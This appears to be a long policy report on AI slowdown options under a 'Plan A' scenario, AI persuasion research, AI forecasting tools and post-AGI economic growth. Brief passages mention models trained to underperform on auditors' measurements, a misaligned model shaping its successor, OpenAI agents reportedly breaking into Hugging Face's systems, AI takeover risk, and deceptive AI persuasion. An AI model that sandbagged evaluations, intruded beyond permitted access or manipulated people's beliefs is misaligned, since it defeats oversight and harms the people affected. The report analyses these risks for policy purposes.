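The August post, which the group worked out in about a week, describes four ways to slow American AI development, including the risk ceiling. The government would start with the simplest and work towards the hardest, using only one of the two options in between.

The first is a *temporary pause* on making frontier models more capable, including models that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving outside customers. Training would stop, but people could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently. Companies could also generate large amounts of training data just before the pause and use it afterwards to make up some of the lost time.

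The second option sets *minimum shares of compute*, for example 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research. That leaves 5 percent for making AI more capable. The group assumes safety research would contribute as much to capabilities as another 5 percent, for an effective total of 10 percent. Leading companies now use about half their compute for AI research and development, so this would be a fivefold cut. On the group's central estimate, it would make takeoff about 3.5 times as long.

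Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, so the AI Futures Project would have companies publish the results and most of the code from their safety research. A company that used its safety share to improve its products would then pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. However, companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The safety share would start at about 5 percent and rise once the rules worked.

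A company could get around the share of compute set aside for customers by having a friendly outside firm generate training data and send it back, so the group would ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data. A limit on shares also weakens as companies buy more chips. If a company's compute grew 2.2 times a year, then after about two years a tenth of it would equal the half it uses for research today. The group would adjust the shares as auditors measured how quickly AI was improving. Companies might train their models to do badly on those measurements, though auditors could look for signs of this in the training records.

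The third option *limits which models can help with AI research*. The group's best guess is to allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would have little effect while progress was slow but a large effect during a fast takeoff. If AI advanced as quickly as in the scenario's race branch, a company that had just built top-expert AI would still be using something closer to the Automated Coder for research. The public would also get new models before the company's own researchers could use them for that work, and a misaligned model would have to wait before it could influence the training of its successor.

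Auditors would have to decide what counts as help. An engineer who asks a new model to explain an error message is getting some help. Exceptions for testing and safety work would be open to abuse. A company could also improve the software around an old model without changing the model, so the regulator would need to test what the whole system could do.

The fourth option, a *risk ceiling*, is the system of outside assessors described above. The group considers it the best option if the government does it well. It rewards companies for steps that a simple speed limit ignores, such as keeping models' reasoning readable or withdrawing a model that staff catch misbehaving. As an example, the group suggests a ceiling of about 1 percent per company per month, assuming that three companies go through an 18-month takeoff and that the country is aiming for a total risk of 40 percent, compared with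 75 percent at full speed.

That figure depends heavily on the number of companies and the length of takeoff. The table assumes that every company runs at the ceiling and that the risks are independent.

| Companies | Length of takeoff | Total risk at 1 percent a month | Monthly ceiling for a 40 percent total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 years | 42 percent | 0.94 percent |
| 3 | 3 years | 66 percent | 0.47 percent |
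| 3 | 6 years | 89 percent | 0.24 percent |
| 24 | 6 years | over 99 percent | 0.03 percent |

The last row is closest to Plan A, in which takeoff lasts about six years and dozens of companies reach the frontier. Under a fixed risk ceiling, a slowdown could add to the total risk, so the government should set a risk budget for the whole period and divide it among the companies. Assessors would then have to distinguish a risk of 0.03 percent from one of 0.3 percent, which nobody knows how to do.

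The risk ceiling is also the easiest of the four to abuse. A risk estimate depends on judgement, so a government could use one to punish a company it disliked, and it would be hard to show that the assessor was biased. A compute rule is harder to misuse because it applies to every company equally and auditors can prove that a company broke it.

None of the four domestic approaches can last long without cooperation from other countries. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, partly because it would have less to copy from them. According to Hamamoto, five of the scenario's authors put the chance of a domestic slowdown without a treaty or sabotage between 8 and 25 percent. All five think a moderate slowdown is worth trying now so that officials learn how to run a stricter one.

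### What people have asked Congress to do

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They asked for the ability to slow down rather than for a slowdown, which probably made the letter easier to sign. The letter is still notable because the signatories know the technology well and many would lose money if its development slowed. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

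Also in July, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in was the main subject of the Senate subcommittee hearing where Kokotajlo testified on 30 September. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he puts the number of agents at about a thousand and warns that a company with automated research would have swarms hundreds of times larger. People would then be like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AIs, relying on the AIs to explain what was happening.

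Hamamoto reports that Kokotajlo recommended that Congress greatly improve transparency in the AI industry and that companies cut the share of compute they use for AI research from about half to roughly 10 percent. The cut amounts to a simpler version of the compute shares in the August post. It would cost companies less than a pause because they could use the rest of their compute for products, safety or lower prices.

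Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, preferred liability, saying "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Liability would give companies a good reason to prevent another incident like the one at Hugging Face. It would do less about the largest risks, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth, and after an AI takeover there would be no court to order it to pay. The senators disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead.

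The Institute for Progress is less convinced that a slowdown is needed. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* finds good evidence of rapid progress towards automated research, but says people understand much less about how much this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. It still favours preparing now, partly because a frightened public might otherwise demand crude measures such as broad bans on new data centres. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* presents the proposals, including how a slowdown should work. Officials would define in advance when automated research becomes too dangerous. If a company crossed that line, they would give it incentives to move resources into safety or into spreading the benefits of existing AI.

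Besides the proposals on monitoring compute, the 23 recommendations include laws on incident reporting, whistleblower protection and disclosure of how companies intend their models to behave. IFP also wants at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget is more than ten times that amount. These measures would be useful under any of the four options, and most would be worth having even if AI progress slowed on its own.

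Congress has not agreed on anything so ambitious. The most prominent bipartisan proposal is the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted in June. Hashim thought it would probably fail, because House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a victory before the midterm elections and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. That week, Irwin (2026) reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that the Senate was still in recess and politicians were busy with other things. Neither bill had become law by early December.

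The Sanders–Casar bill would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to the magazine *Reason*. In November Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress. This narrower ban would be a much stricter form of the third option and would raise the same problem of deciding what counts as help.

Two outside blueprints are closer to ordinary regulation. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would have a regulator set minimum safety standards for a handful of the largest developers. States could still pass stricter laws. The system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Congress could then replace a regulator that had come to serve the industry, but the industry could also end the regulation by blocking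 the renewal vote. If Congress passed it in 2027, it would expire in 2036, just after AI reaches top-expert level in the scenario.

The other blueprint comes from OpenAI, which wants a federal framework that builds on laws in California, New York and Illinois. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that the company published the blueprint a day after the June executive order and the same week its chief executive met congressional leaders. This looks like the agenda-setting that worried the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed, but that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

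### Making government work better

A good law would achieve little if nobody in government understood the technology. The AI Futures Project expects industry to put tens of trillions of dollars' worth of pressure on officials not to regulate AI, while an angry public demands regulation. It asks for ways to help government cope, from easier technical hiring to constitutional amendments, and thinks some reforms that are impossible now may become possible as society changes.

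Hiring is the easiest place to start. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the group, points out that the government can already appoint experts directly, borrow staff from universities and nonprofits, or create a reserve of AI specialists under the Defense Production Act. The obstacles are low pay, tests of political loyalty and managers who don't understand AI. Marsh suggests that the old employers of borrowed staff could keep paying most of their salaries. This would solve the pay problem, but officials would have to check who funds those employers, or money from the AI industry could end up paying the people who regulate it.

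Marsh also proposes a joint committee of both houses of Congress, with its own expert staff and the power to summon company leaders. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* made a similar proposal in late 2026. One precedent is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946. It gave a few members expertise in a secretive technology, but it supported nuclear power so strongly that critics doubted it could oversee the industry, and Congress abolished it in 1977. Marsh would limit the AI committee to two years, which would give it less time to become a similar supporter of the AI industry.

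A more capable government could also be more dangerous. Marsh acknowledges that new talent might help a president take control of the AI industry, but considers this a minor risk compared with company leaders acting in secret. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes building up the government's ability to regulate while avoiding heavy regulation for now. This appeals to people who disagree about AI risk, but a later administration with worse intentions would have the same staff and powers available to it.

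Constitutional amendments could set firmer limits, but they need approval from two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. The fastest amendment to be ratified lowered the voting age to 18. The states approved it in 100 days in 1971, but people had campaigned for the change since the 1940s. If takeoff lasted a year, an amendment would probably have to be ready before takeoff began. Plan A's slower takeoff would leave time to write one.

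The strongest case for an amendment is that a president could find it easier to break the law once AIs do much of the government's work. Today, a president who wants to do so needs help from soldiers, police and officials, and some of them may refuse. AIs would refuse only if somebody had trained them to. An amendment could require any AI that exercises government power to put the law above any official's orders, and could give courts and both parties in Congress the right to inspect how it was trained.

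Ordinary legislation could do part of this sooner. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that Congress can't write rules in advance for every choice the government makes about its AI systems, but shouldn't simply trust the executive branch. It proposes that Congress approve high-risk uses before they begin, much as the Senate confirms senior officials. This check would be weak if the president's party controlled Congress, unless approval also required some votes from the other party.

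Replying to a critic, one of the scenario's authors conceded that governments could begin with Plan A and then switch to a more authoritarian version. He argued that the alternatives have the same problem, and that Plan A at least spreads frontier AI across more companies and countries and lets the public see more of what they do. Those measures would make it harder for one company to seize power, but they would do less to stop a government, which can give orders to every company on its territory.

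## Limits on persuasion and tools for better judgement

Plan A would restrict how persuasive AI may be. The AI Futures Project considers a concrete standard extremely important for human autonomy, but it has not worked out where teaching ends and persuasion begins. Regulators could not enforce the restriction without a way to tell when someone has broken it.

Existing definitions don't settle which AI persuasion Plan A should limit. El-Sayed and Brown (2024) quote one that covers any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, which is broad enough to include teaching arithmetic. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. But presenting people with a large volume of true, one-sided facts would count as persuasion under that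 definition, and Plan A might still aim to limit it. Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024) recommended developing a law against "bad persuasion", which would also need a definition of the persuasion to be limited.

### Five tests for a chatbot's advice

Suppose a city is voting on whether to raise its sales tax from 8 to 9 percent to pay for twice as many buses. The average household would pay about $300 more a year, and poorer households would pay a larger share of their income. An undecided voter asks a chatbot for advice. The table shows five ways a regulator could judge the reply and how each could go wrong.

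| Test | Bad advice that would pass | Good advice that would suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim is true | It describes the new buses accurately and never mentions who pays most | It is balanced but gets one bus route wrong |
| The chatbot discloses its aim | It admits that its owner supports the tax, then gives only that side | It is fair, but the voter dismisses it because of a notice about the owner |
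| The model argues either side equally well | A campaign uses an even-handed model to argue only for the tax | It is better at refuting a false rumour about the tax than at defending it |
| The voter endorses the change later | It misleads the voter, who never finds out | The voter regrets following it because the city later cancels the buses |
| Beliefs change only a little | It moves a million voters by one point each | It corrects a voter who thought the tax would rise to 18 percent |

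Requiring AI models to be truthful would do some good. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), AI models argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. Models allowed to lie could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and the truth had no consistent advantage. Telling a model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. The requirement would help less in a debate over a sales tax, because a campaigner can argue well for either side without saying anything false.

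Disclosure is weaker protection. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 people talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against their party reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28 percent. Because ChatGPT was correcting false beliefs, the warning led people to keep more of them.

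The models that Costello and colleagues tested came fairly close to arguing both sides equally well, which is a reason not to rely on a test of whether a model does so. A regulator could limit the test to questions on which informed people disagree, but would then have to decide which questions those are. The experiments also count against asking people later whether they are happy with the change in their views. Participants who heard the AI argue for a conspiracy rated it as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than those who heard it argue against one.

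A cap on belief change is the easiest rule to measure, but it would treat corrections and deceptions alike. It also wouldn't cover changes in behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on both political behaviour and attitudes. A chatbot might persuade the voter to stay at home on polling day without changing their opinion of the tax.

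A better standard might measure how much a voter's view changes when a second adviser supplies the strongest fact-checked points that the chatbot left out. The view should change little if the chatbot's explanation was fair, but it might move a long way back if the voter had heard only half the case. Costello and colleagues found that corrections reversed the effect of AI that promoted conspiracies, so this method can probably expose crude deception. Regulators could run the test with paid volunteers, without reading customers' private conversations. The test would work less well for disputes about values, because nobody can fact-check whether more buses are worth $300 a year.

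### What makes AI persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation of up to ten turns. The researchers compared these participants with people who had no persuasive conversation.

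| Change to the AI | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Using a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Training with ten times more compute | 1.6 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 |

Plan A's limits on compute would do little to limit persuasion. Choosing among the model's candidate replies raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

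The team also checked 466,769 of the models' claims. The methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. Models were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with information, and each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. One plausible explanation for the loss of accuracy is that a model pushed to produce more facts runs out of reliable ones.

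Some of the same researchers compared AI with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. Three of the experiments measured changes in political attitudes.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
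| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and averaged eight hours of paid preparation. Many then spent two four-hour sessions practising with the AI that had beaten them and studying what it would have said in their place. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance.

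The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

That cap changed several things at once, so it doesn't prove that the number of claims was responsible. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that seven frontier models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. In its 4,790 conversations, calls to action were associated with larger shifts in attitude, but explicit sources and numbers were not, which complicates the explanation.

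Regulators could enforce a speed limit without judging anyone's arguments, but it would weaken AI's ability to teach as well as its ability to persuade. Slowing the AI lowered participants' ratings of how much they had learned by about 12 points, as much as it lowered their ratings of its arguments.

Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up. This is another reason not to rely on people's own judgement of whether a chatbot has treated them fairly.

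The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants talked with an AI or a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

These effects faded. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when people were contacted again 5 to 10 months later, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. But even an effect that fades this much could still influence a vote if the advice is given the day before.

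Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, doubts that AI is yet more persuasive than professionals in the real world. The participants were paid, and a typical conversation in the first 2026 experiment lasted 14 minutes. Few campaigns can hold a stranger's attention that long. A voter who asks a chatbot for advice has already offered that attention, so the laboratory results probably apply better to advice than to advertising. They are less informative about other kinds of influence that Linch considers, such as building a relationship over months.

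### Forecasters, fact-checkers and advisers

Plan A also counts on AI to improve public judgement. Its supplement *AI for Epistemics* (epistemics means how people form and test their beliefs) is listed under "Speculative Analysis" on the AI Futures Project's site. In the account on Astral Codex Ten, today's forecasting tools develop into a wide range of AI advisers that voters, politicians and the media use to guide decisions. The story relies heavily on these advisers because they create the political will for its reforms by convincing people that the recommended policies will work. Without a standard for persuasion, a regulator would struggle to permit these advisers while banning other AI that is just as convincing.

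Forecasting has the best evidence behind it, because events eventually show who was right. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. Most are ordinary frontier models inside a program that guides them through a long research process (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). One founder told Alexander that such a system had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. The benchmarks are better evidence than this anecdote, since founders whose systems lose money have less reason to talk about it. Hiring a team of expert human forecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so cheap AI could bring good forecasts to decisions as small as a city's bus tax.

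A voter deciding on a bus tax needs a conditional forecast of how many people will ride the bus if the tax passes and how many if it fails. Alexander lists conditional forecasting among the abilities that researchers still have to test. Only one of the two outcomes will happen, so nobody can check the other half of the forecast. Researchers could collect forecasts before hundreds of local tax votes and then study the closest results. Cities that narrowly passed a tax should resemble those that narrowly rejected one, so the difference in ridership would show roughly how much the tax changed it.

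AI is needed for fact-checking mainly because it is fast. A person who spent ten minutes on each of the 37 claims in a typical AI conversation would need about six hours. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers agreed closely on how many checkable claims a conversation contained (a correlation of 0.87), but counting claims is easier than judging them. Some evidence suggests that good information spreads. Costello and colleagues found that AI arguments against conspiracy theories greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote afterwards, while arguments for them had little effect. Still, a tool that checks one claim at a time would not flag a one-sided list of true facts about the bus tax.

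The case for AI advisers rests more on argument than on trials. The researcher Carl Shulman, on 80,000 Hours, describes many ways that credible AI advisers could have helped the world avoid COVID-19, but leaders would have needed a reason to believe them. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, treats as open whether people are justified in basing beliefs on the outputs of systems they struggle to understand. An adviser on a new kind of crisis also lacks the kind of track record that can earn a forecaster trust.

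A trusted AI adviser could also do great damage. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* gives the example of an AI that persuades somebody that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. Under Plan A, a leader could at least ask models from several rival companies. That would help only if the models didn't have the same flaw, and shared flaws are more likely when companies can read and copy each other's methods.

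### Whether the tools lack research or users

A reader of the follow-up post objects that most of these tools don't need more research. The reader argues that some, such as AI that criticises drafts of blog posts, already exist and need only more users, that others need lobbying, for instance to get AI fact-checks into news reports, and that the rest belong to alignment research. The reader also cites a 2023 survey that found low literacy in 28 percent of American adults, and wonders what arguments could reach them. Chatbots can explain things in simple language, however. In the 2026 experiments, AI also outperformed human persuaders by a wider margin among people who knew less about the issue. An AI adviser might therefore help or mislead those people more than others, depending on how good it is.

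Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* partly supports the objection. It names adoption and trust as a bottleneck, since even very good tools don't help if nobody uses them. But it also says developers need a way to measure whether a tool is good, which is fairly straightforward for forecasts and much harder for tasks such as clarifying a concept. The objection is therefore strongest for forecasting and weakest for general advice. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* recommends demonstrating AI advice to governments and frontier AI companies early, so that they invest in it before making their most important decisions.

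A trial could show whether the bigger problem is getting officials to use forecasting tools or improving the tools themselves. Researchers could offer a tool, with training, to a random half of 200 city governments and follow all 200 for two years. If few officials opened it, adoption would be the bigger problem. If they used it regularly but estimated costs and bus ridership no better than officials in the other cities, the tool would need more research.

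## Economic growth, robots and the AI industry

Under Plan A, extraordinary economic growth would fund both the defence budget and an income for people who lose their jobs. In the follow-up post, the AI Futures Project describes two views on whether this growth will happen. Mainstream economists expect output to keep growing by about 3 percent a year. The post's author expects superhuman AI to make growth explosive, and even faster than in the scenario if governments don't regulate it. The author thinks this divide partly explains why economists have done so little work on the effects of human-level AI.

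### Why growth forecasts differ so much

Economists often split growth into its sources:

growth in output = growth in productivity + 0.4 × growth in capital + 0.6 × growth in labour

Capital means machines, buildings and software, and the weights roughly match the shares of national income that go to capital and to workers. If productivity grows by 1 percent a year, capital by 3 percent and labour by 0.5 percent, output grows by 2.5 percent. A country can't speed up growth for long by building more machines, because it runs out of people to operate them.

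AI and robots could remove that limit, because factories can make them. Growth in a fully automated economy would depend on how quickly machines can produce more machines:

growth = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out

If each dollar of machines produces a dollar of output a year, owners reinvest half of the output, and a tenth of the machines wear out each year, the economy grows by 40 percent a year and doubles in about two years, even without new inventions. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing the research, find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* argues that, on a simple model of this kind, the economy could plausibly double every month or so.

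The argument for slower growth is that the tasks machines can't yet do, which Jones and Tonetti call weak links, will hold it back. They calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87 percent of their productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did.

For example, suppose AI makes 90 percent of all work 100 times cheaper and leaves the other 10 percent unchanged. The cost of producing a given output falls to 10.9 percent of what it was, so the economy can produce about nine times as much. If the change takes 30 years, growth averages 7.7 percent a year. If it takes three years, output more than doubles every year, and then growth stalls. Weak links therefore limit the size of a growth explosion, but its speed depends on how fast automation spreads.

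Published forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth differ widely. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise American productivity by 0.71 percent over a decade, with Anton Korinek, whose scenarios reach growth of 18 percent a year. Part of the gap comes from different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. But in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists considered a scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperformed all software engineers and robots could do every task in an autonomous factory. On average, they gave this scenario a 14 percent chance. If it happened, the median economist still predicted growth similar to some of the most productive periods in recent American history. Many economists therefore doubt that even very capable AI would cause explosive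 growth, at least by 2050.

A few recent economic models include such AI. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models modest, substantial and extreme change up to 2030, and includes the time that displaced workers spend looking for jobs in other occupations. In the modest case, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* compares a world of autonomous AI agents with one where AI remains a tool. The agents add an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual growth, which makes the economy about 3.6 times larger by 2045.

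Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) comes closer to the authors' view. It links investment in compute to the share of tasks that AI can do, and that share to economic growth. According to Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux*, the model still predicts explosive growth near full automation even when it includes investor uncertainty and delays while workers change jobs. It predicts growth of 12 percent a year once AI does 40 percent of tasks. However, Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* acknowledges that the model lets AI replace manual workers without robots. Under the model's default settings, the world immediately spends a fifth of its output on AI.

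In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks. They concluded that it is plausible but that nobody should be highly confident in it. That still seems right, but the dispute may become testable before full automation. If AI did 40 percent of today's tasks and growth remained near 3 percent, that would be strong evidence against the theory behind *GATE*.

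### What the authors' model produces

The group's economic model estimates how output and jobs would change under Plan A's limits on chips and robots. Some figures may have changed between versions of the scenario, so the table gives the source of each.

| Scenario figure | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in 2032 | About 50 percent | Hamamoto, October |
| Yearly US growth, 2033 to 2039 | A little over 80 percent | *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review |
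| Share of labour done by AIs and robots, by value | 20 percent in 2032, 85 percent in 2035 | Hamamoto, October |
| Americans in paid work | 8 percent in 2036–37 | 80,000 Hours, July |
| Employment rate | 17 percent in 2038, down from 52 percent in 2033 | Hamamoto, October |
| Yearly dividend per American adult | $45,000 in 2032, about $1 million by 2035 | Hamamoto, October |

The two employment figures are inconsistent, because employment is falling throughout these years. The group has either revised the number or used two definitions. The dividend figures look more stable, since Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab* reported the same amounts days after the launch.

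The Citizen's Dividend distributes most of the fees that companies pay for permits to build compute and robots. *Plan A by AI 2040* gives a US cap of 80 million robots in 2032 and a price of around $200,000 per robot permit. If 60 million of those robots were new that year, their permits would raise $12 trillion. The first payment of $45,000 to each of about 270 million adults would also cost about $12 trillion, so it is consistent with the permit price.

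The payment for 2035 is harder to reconcile with the rest of the model. If American output grew by 3 percent a year until 2031, 50 percent in 2032 and 80 percent a year after that, it would rise from about $31 trillion in 2025 to $324 trillion in 2035. A million dollars for every adult would total $270 trillion, or 83 percent of 2035 output. Faster growth before 2032 would reduce the share, but the government would still collect most of the economy's income as fees. Recipients would also have to reinvest much of the money, or growth would slow, so a better model should track who saves.

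Hamamoto reports that the authors are uncertain about these numbers and confident only that AI will transform the economy. Automation would make most goods and much mental work very cheap, but land would become more expensive, so $1 million wouldn't necessarily buy a house in a popular city. People outside the United States would receive an average of only $1,200 a year at first and $9,000 later, which the authors call "a concession to political reality".

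A dividend also leaves people dependent on the government that pays it. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, warns that full automation could make every state resemble an oil state, whose rulers can ignore citizens because the state doesn't need their taxes. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Controlling the Capital After AGI* points out that rich countries already support many people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly. But today's pensioners live among workers and voters who expect to need pensions themselves. If few people worked, the dividend would need stronger legal protection than an annual budget gives it.

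### How fast robots could multiply

The robot doubling time is how long robots and factories take to double the number of robots. *The Industrial Explosion* says the most recent doubling of the world's robot stock took about six years, and that abundant AI labour could cut this to around one year. The follow-up post recommends a series by Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, as the best analysis of the question.

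Binder uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. Steelmaking needs ore and electricity, for instance, and power stations need steel. He adds the equipment each industry uses and how quickly it wears out, assumes robots and computers replace all workers, and calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself.

| Assumptions | Doubling time |
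|---|---|
| Present methods, all output reinvested | 9 months to 1.2 years |
| Present methods, some output consumed | 1.2 to 2.2 years |
| Methods redesigned for cheap robot labour, all output reinvested | 4 to 8 months |
| First doubling of energy output, starting from today's economy | 4 to 5 years |

The first two rows come from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* and allow for construction delays and costlier mining. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder removes offices and other things that only human workers need, and lets industries return to older methods, some from 1947, that used more labour and less machinery.

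*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* explains why energy output takes so long to double the first time. Today's economy produces plenty of consumer goods but too little machinery, and power stations are slow and expensive to build. Once the economy has shifted towards heavy industry, energy output doubles again in about half the time.

The robots are a small part of the cost. Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock could do $260,000 of work a year at $30 an hour, so it would pay for itself in six weeks. Oil is a tighter constraint, because building an economy four times as large with current methods would use up most of the remaining reserves. Switching to solar power, batteries and nuclear plants would bring the doubling time closer to two years. Copper ore would also get poorer, though aluminium can replace copper in most wiring.

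A commenter on the first part thinks advanced chips could be the real bottleneck, because their supply chain is complex and takes years to expand. Binder replies that chips make up little of the capital an automated economy needs. That depends on his assumption that an AI needs about as much computation as a human brain. He accepts that growth could be much slower if AI needs a thousand times more, but he expects the cost to fall quickly.

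Another commenter asks who would buy so much. People may not want twice as many goods every year, but companies and governments could keep buying factories or weapons to stay ahead of their rivals. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, and somebody who reposted the interview objected that it shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely one is. The objection is fair, because input-output tables don't account for strikes, planning disputes or investors who change their minds.

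Binder's estimates also raise doubts about Plan A's numbers. His American economy has about 20 million robots four years after full automation, and at one doubling a year it would reach 80 million after six. In the scenario, the United States has a cap of 80 million robots in 2032, three years before AI matches top experts in every field. Either the robot boom starts long before full automation, or the industry couldn't build enough robots to reach the cap. Binder reports that Epoch AI considers production of 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year plausible by 2030 under aggressive assumptions. If factories made 15 million in 2030 and doubled their output each year, they would make 105 million in total by the end of 2032, and the United States would need most of them to reach its cap.

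A modeller could compare the plans by keeping Binder's tables and varying what governments allow and how much people consume. Military competition under the race or sabotage plans would probably raise reinvestment. Under Plan A, permits would slow the robot industry and the dividend would raise consumption.

### Limiting machines that have no common unit

Cap and trade lets companies decide who uses the permits. Suppose a government issues permits for 100 chips and gives two companies 50 each. One expects to earn $50,000 from each extra chip and the other $20,000. The first buys permits from the second at a price between those amounts, and the total stays at 100. If each permit covers a set number of operations per second, a chip that is twice as fast needs twice as many permits, so companies can't evade the cap by making chips faster.

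In the scenario, the Consortium caps the growth of both robots and compute at fourfold a year and confines AI-run industry to monitored special economic zones. Fourfold annual growth means doubling every six months, which is faster than Binder expects a mature automated economy to grow using present methods. The cap would therefore limit growth mostly in the early years, when a small robot industry can grow quickly by taking over car factories and their suppliers. A cap meant to slow the economy later would have to be much tighter.

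Requiring a permit for each robot would work badly because robots differ so much. Third Way's *Are Robots the New Chatbots?* notes that Amazon uses more than 750,000 in its warehouses, including flat, wheeled machines that carry shelves. At $200,000 per permit, that fleet would cost more than $150 billion to license, and few shelf carriers would be worth the price. Companies would also combine several machines into one robot with many arms to reduce the number of permits they needed.

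| Unit | What it would get wrong | How companies could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | A 240-tonne mining truck would count as 4,000 humanoids of 60 kilograms | Use lighter materials |
| Power | A one-megawatt excavator would count as 1,000 humanoids that draw a kilowatt each | Fit more efficient motors |
| Work output | The same robot does more after a software update | Save improvements until after the test |
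| Factory capacity | It ignores robots already in use | Convert ordinary car factories, or make robots last longer |

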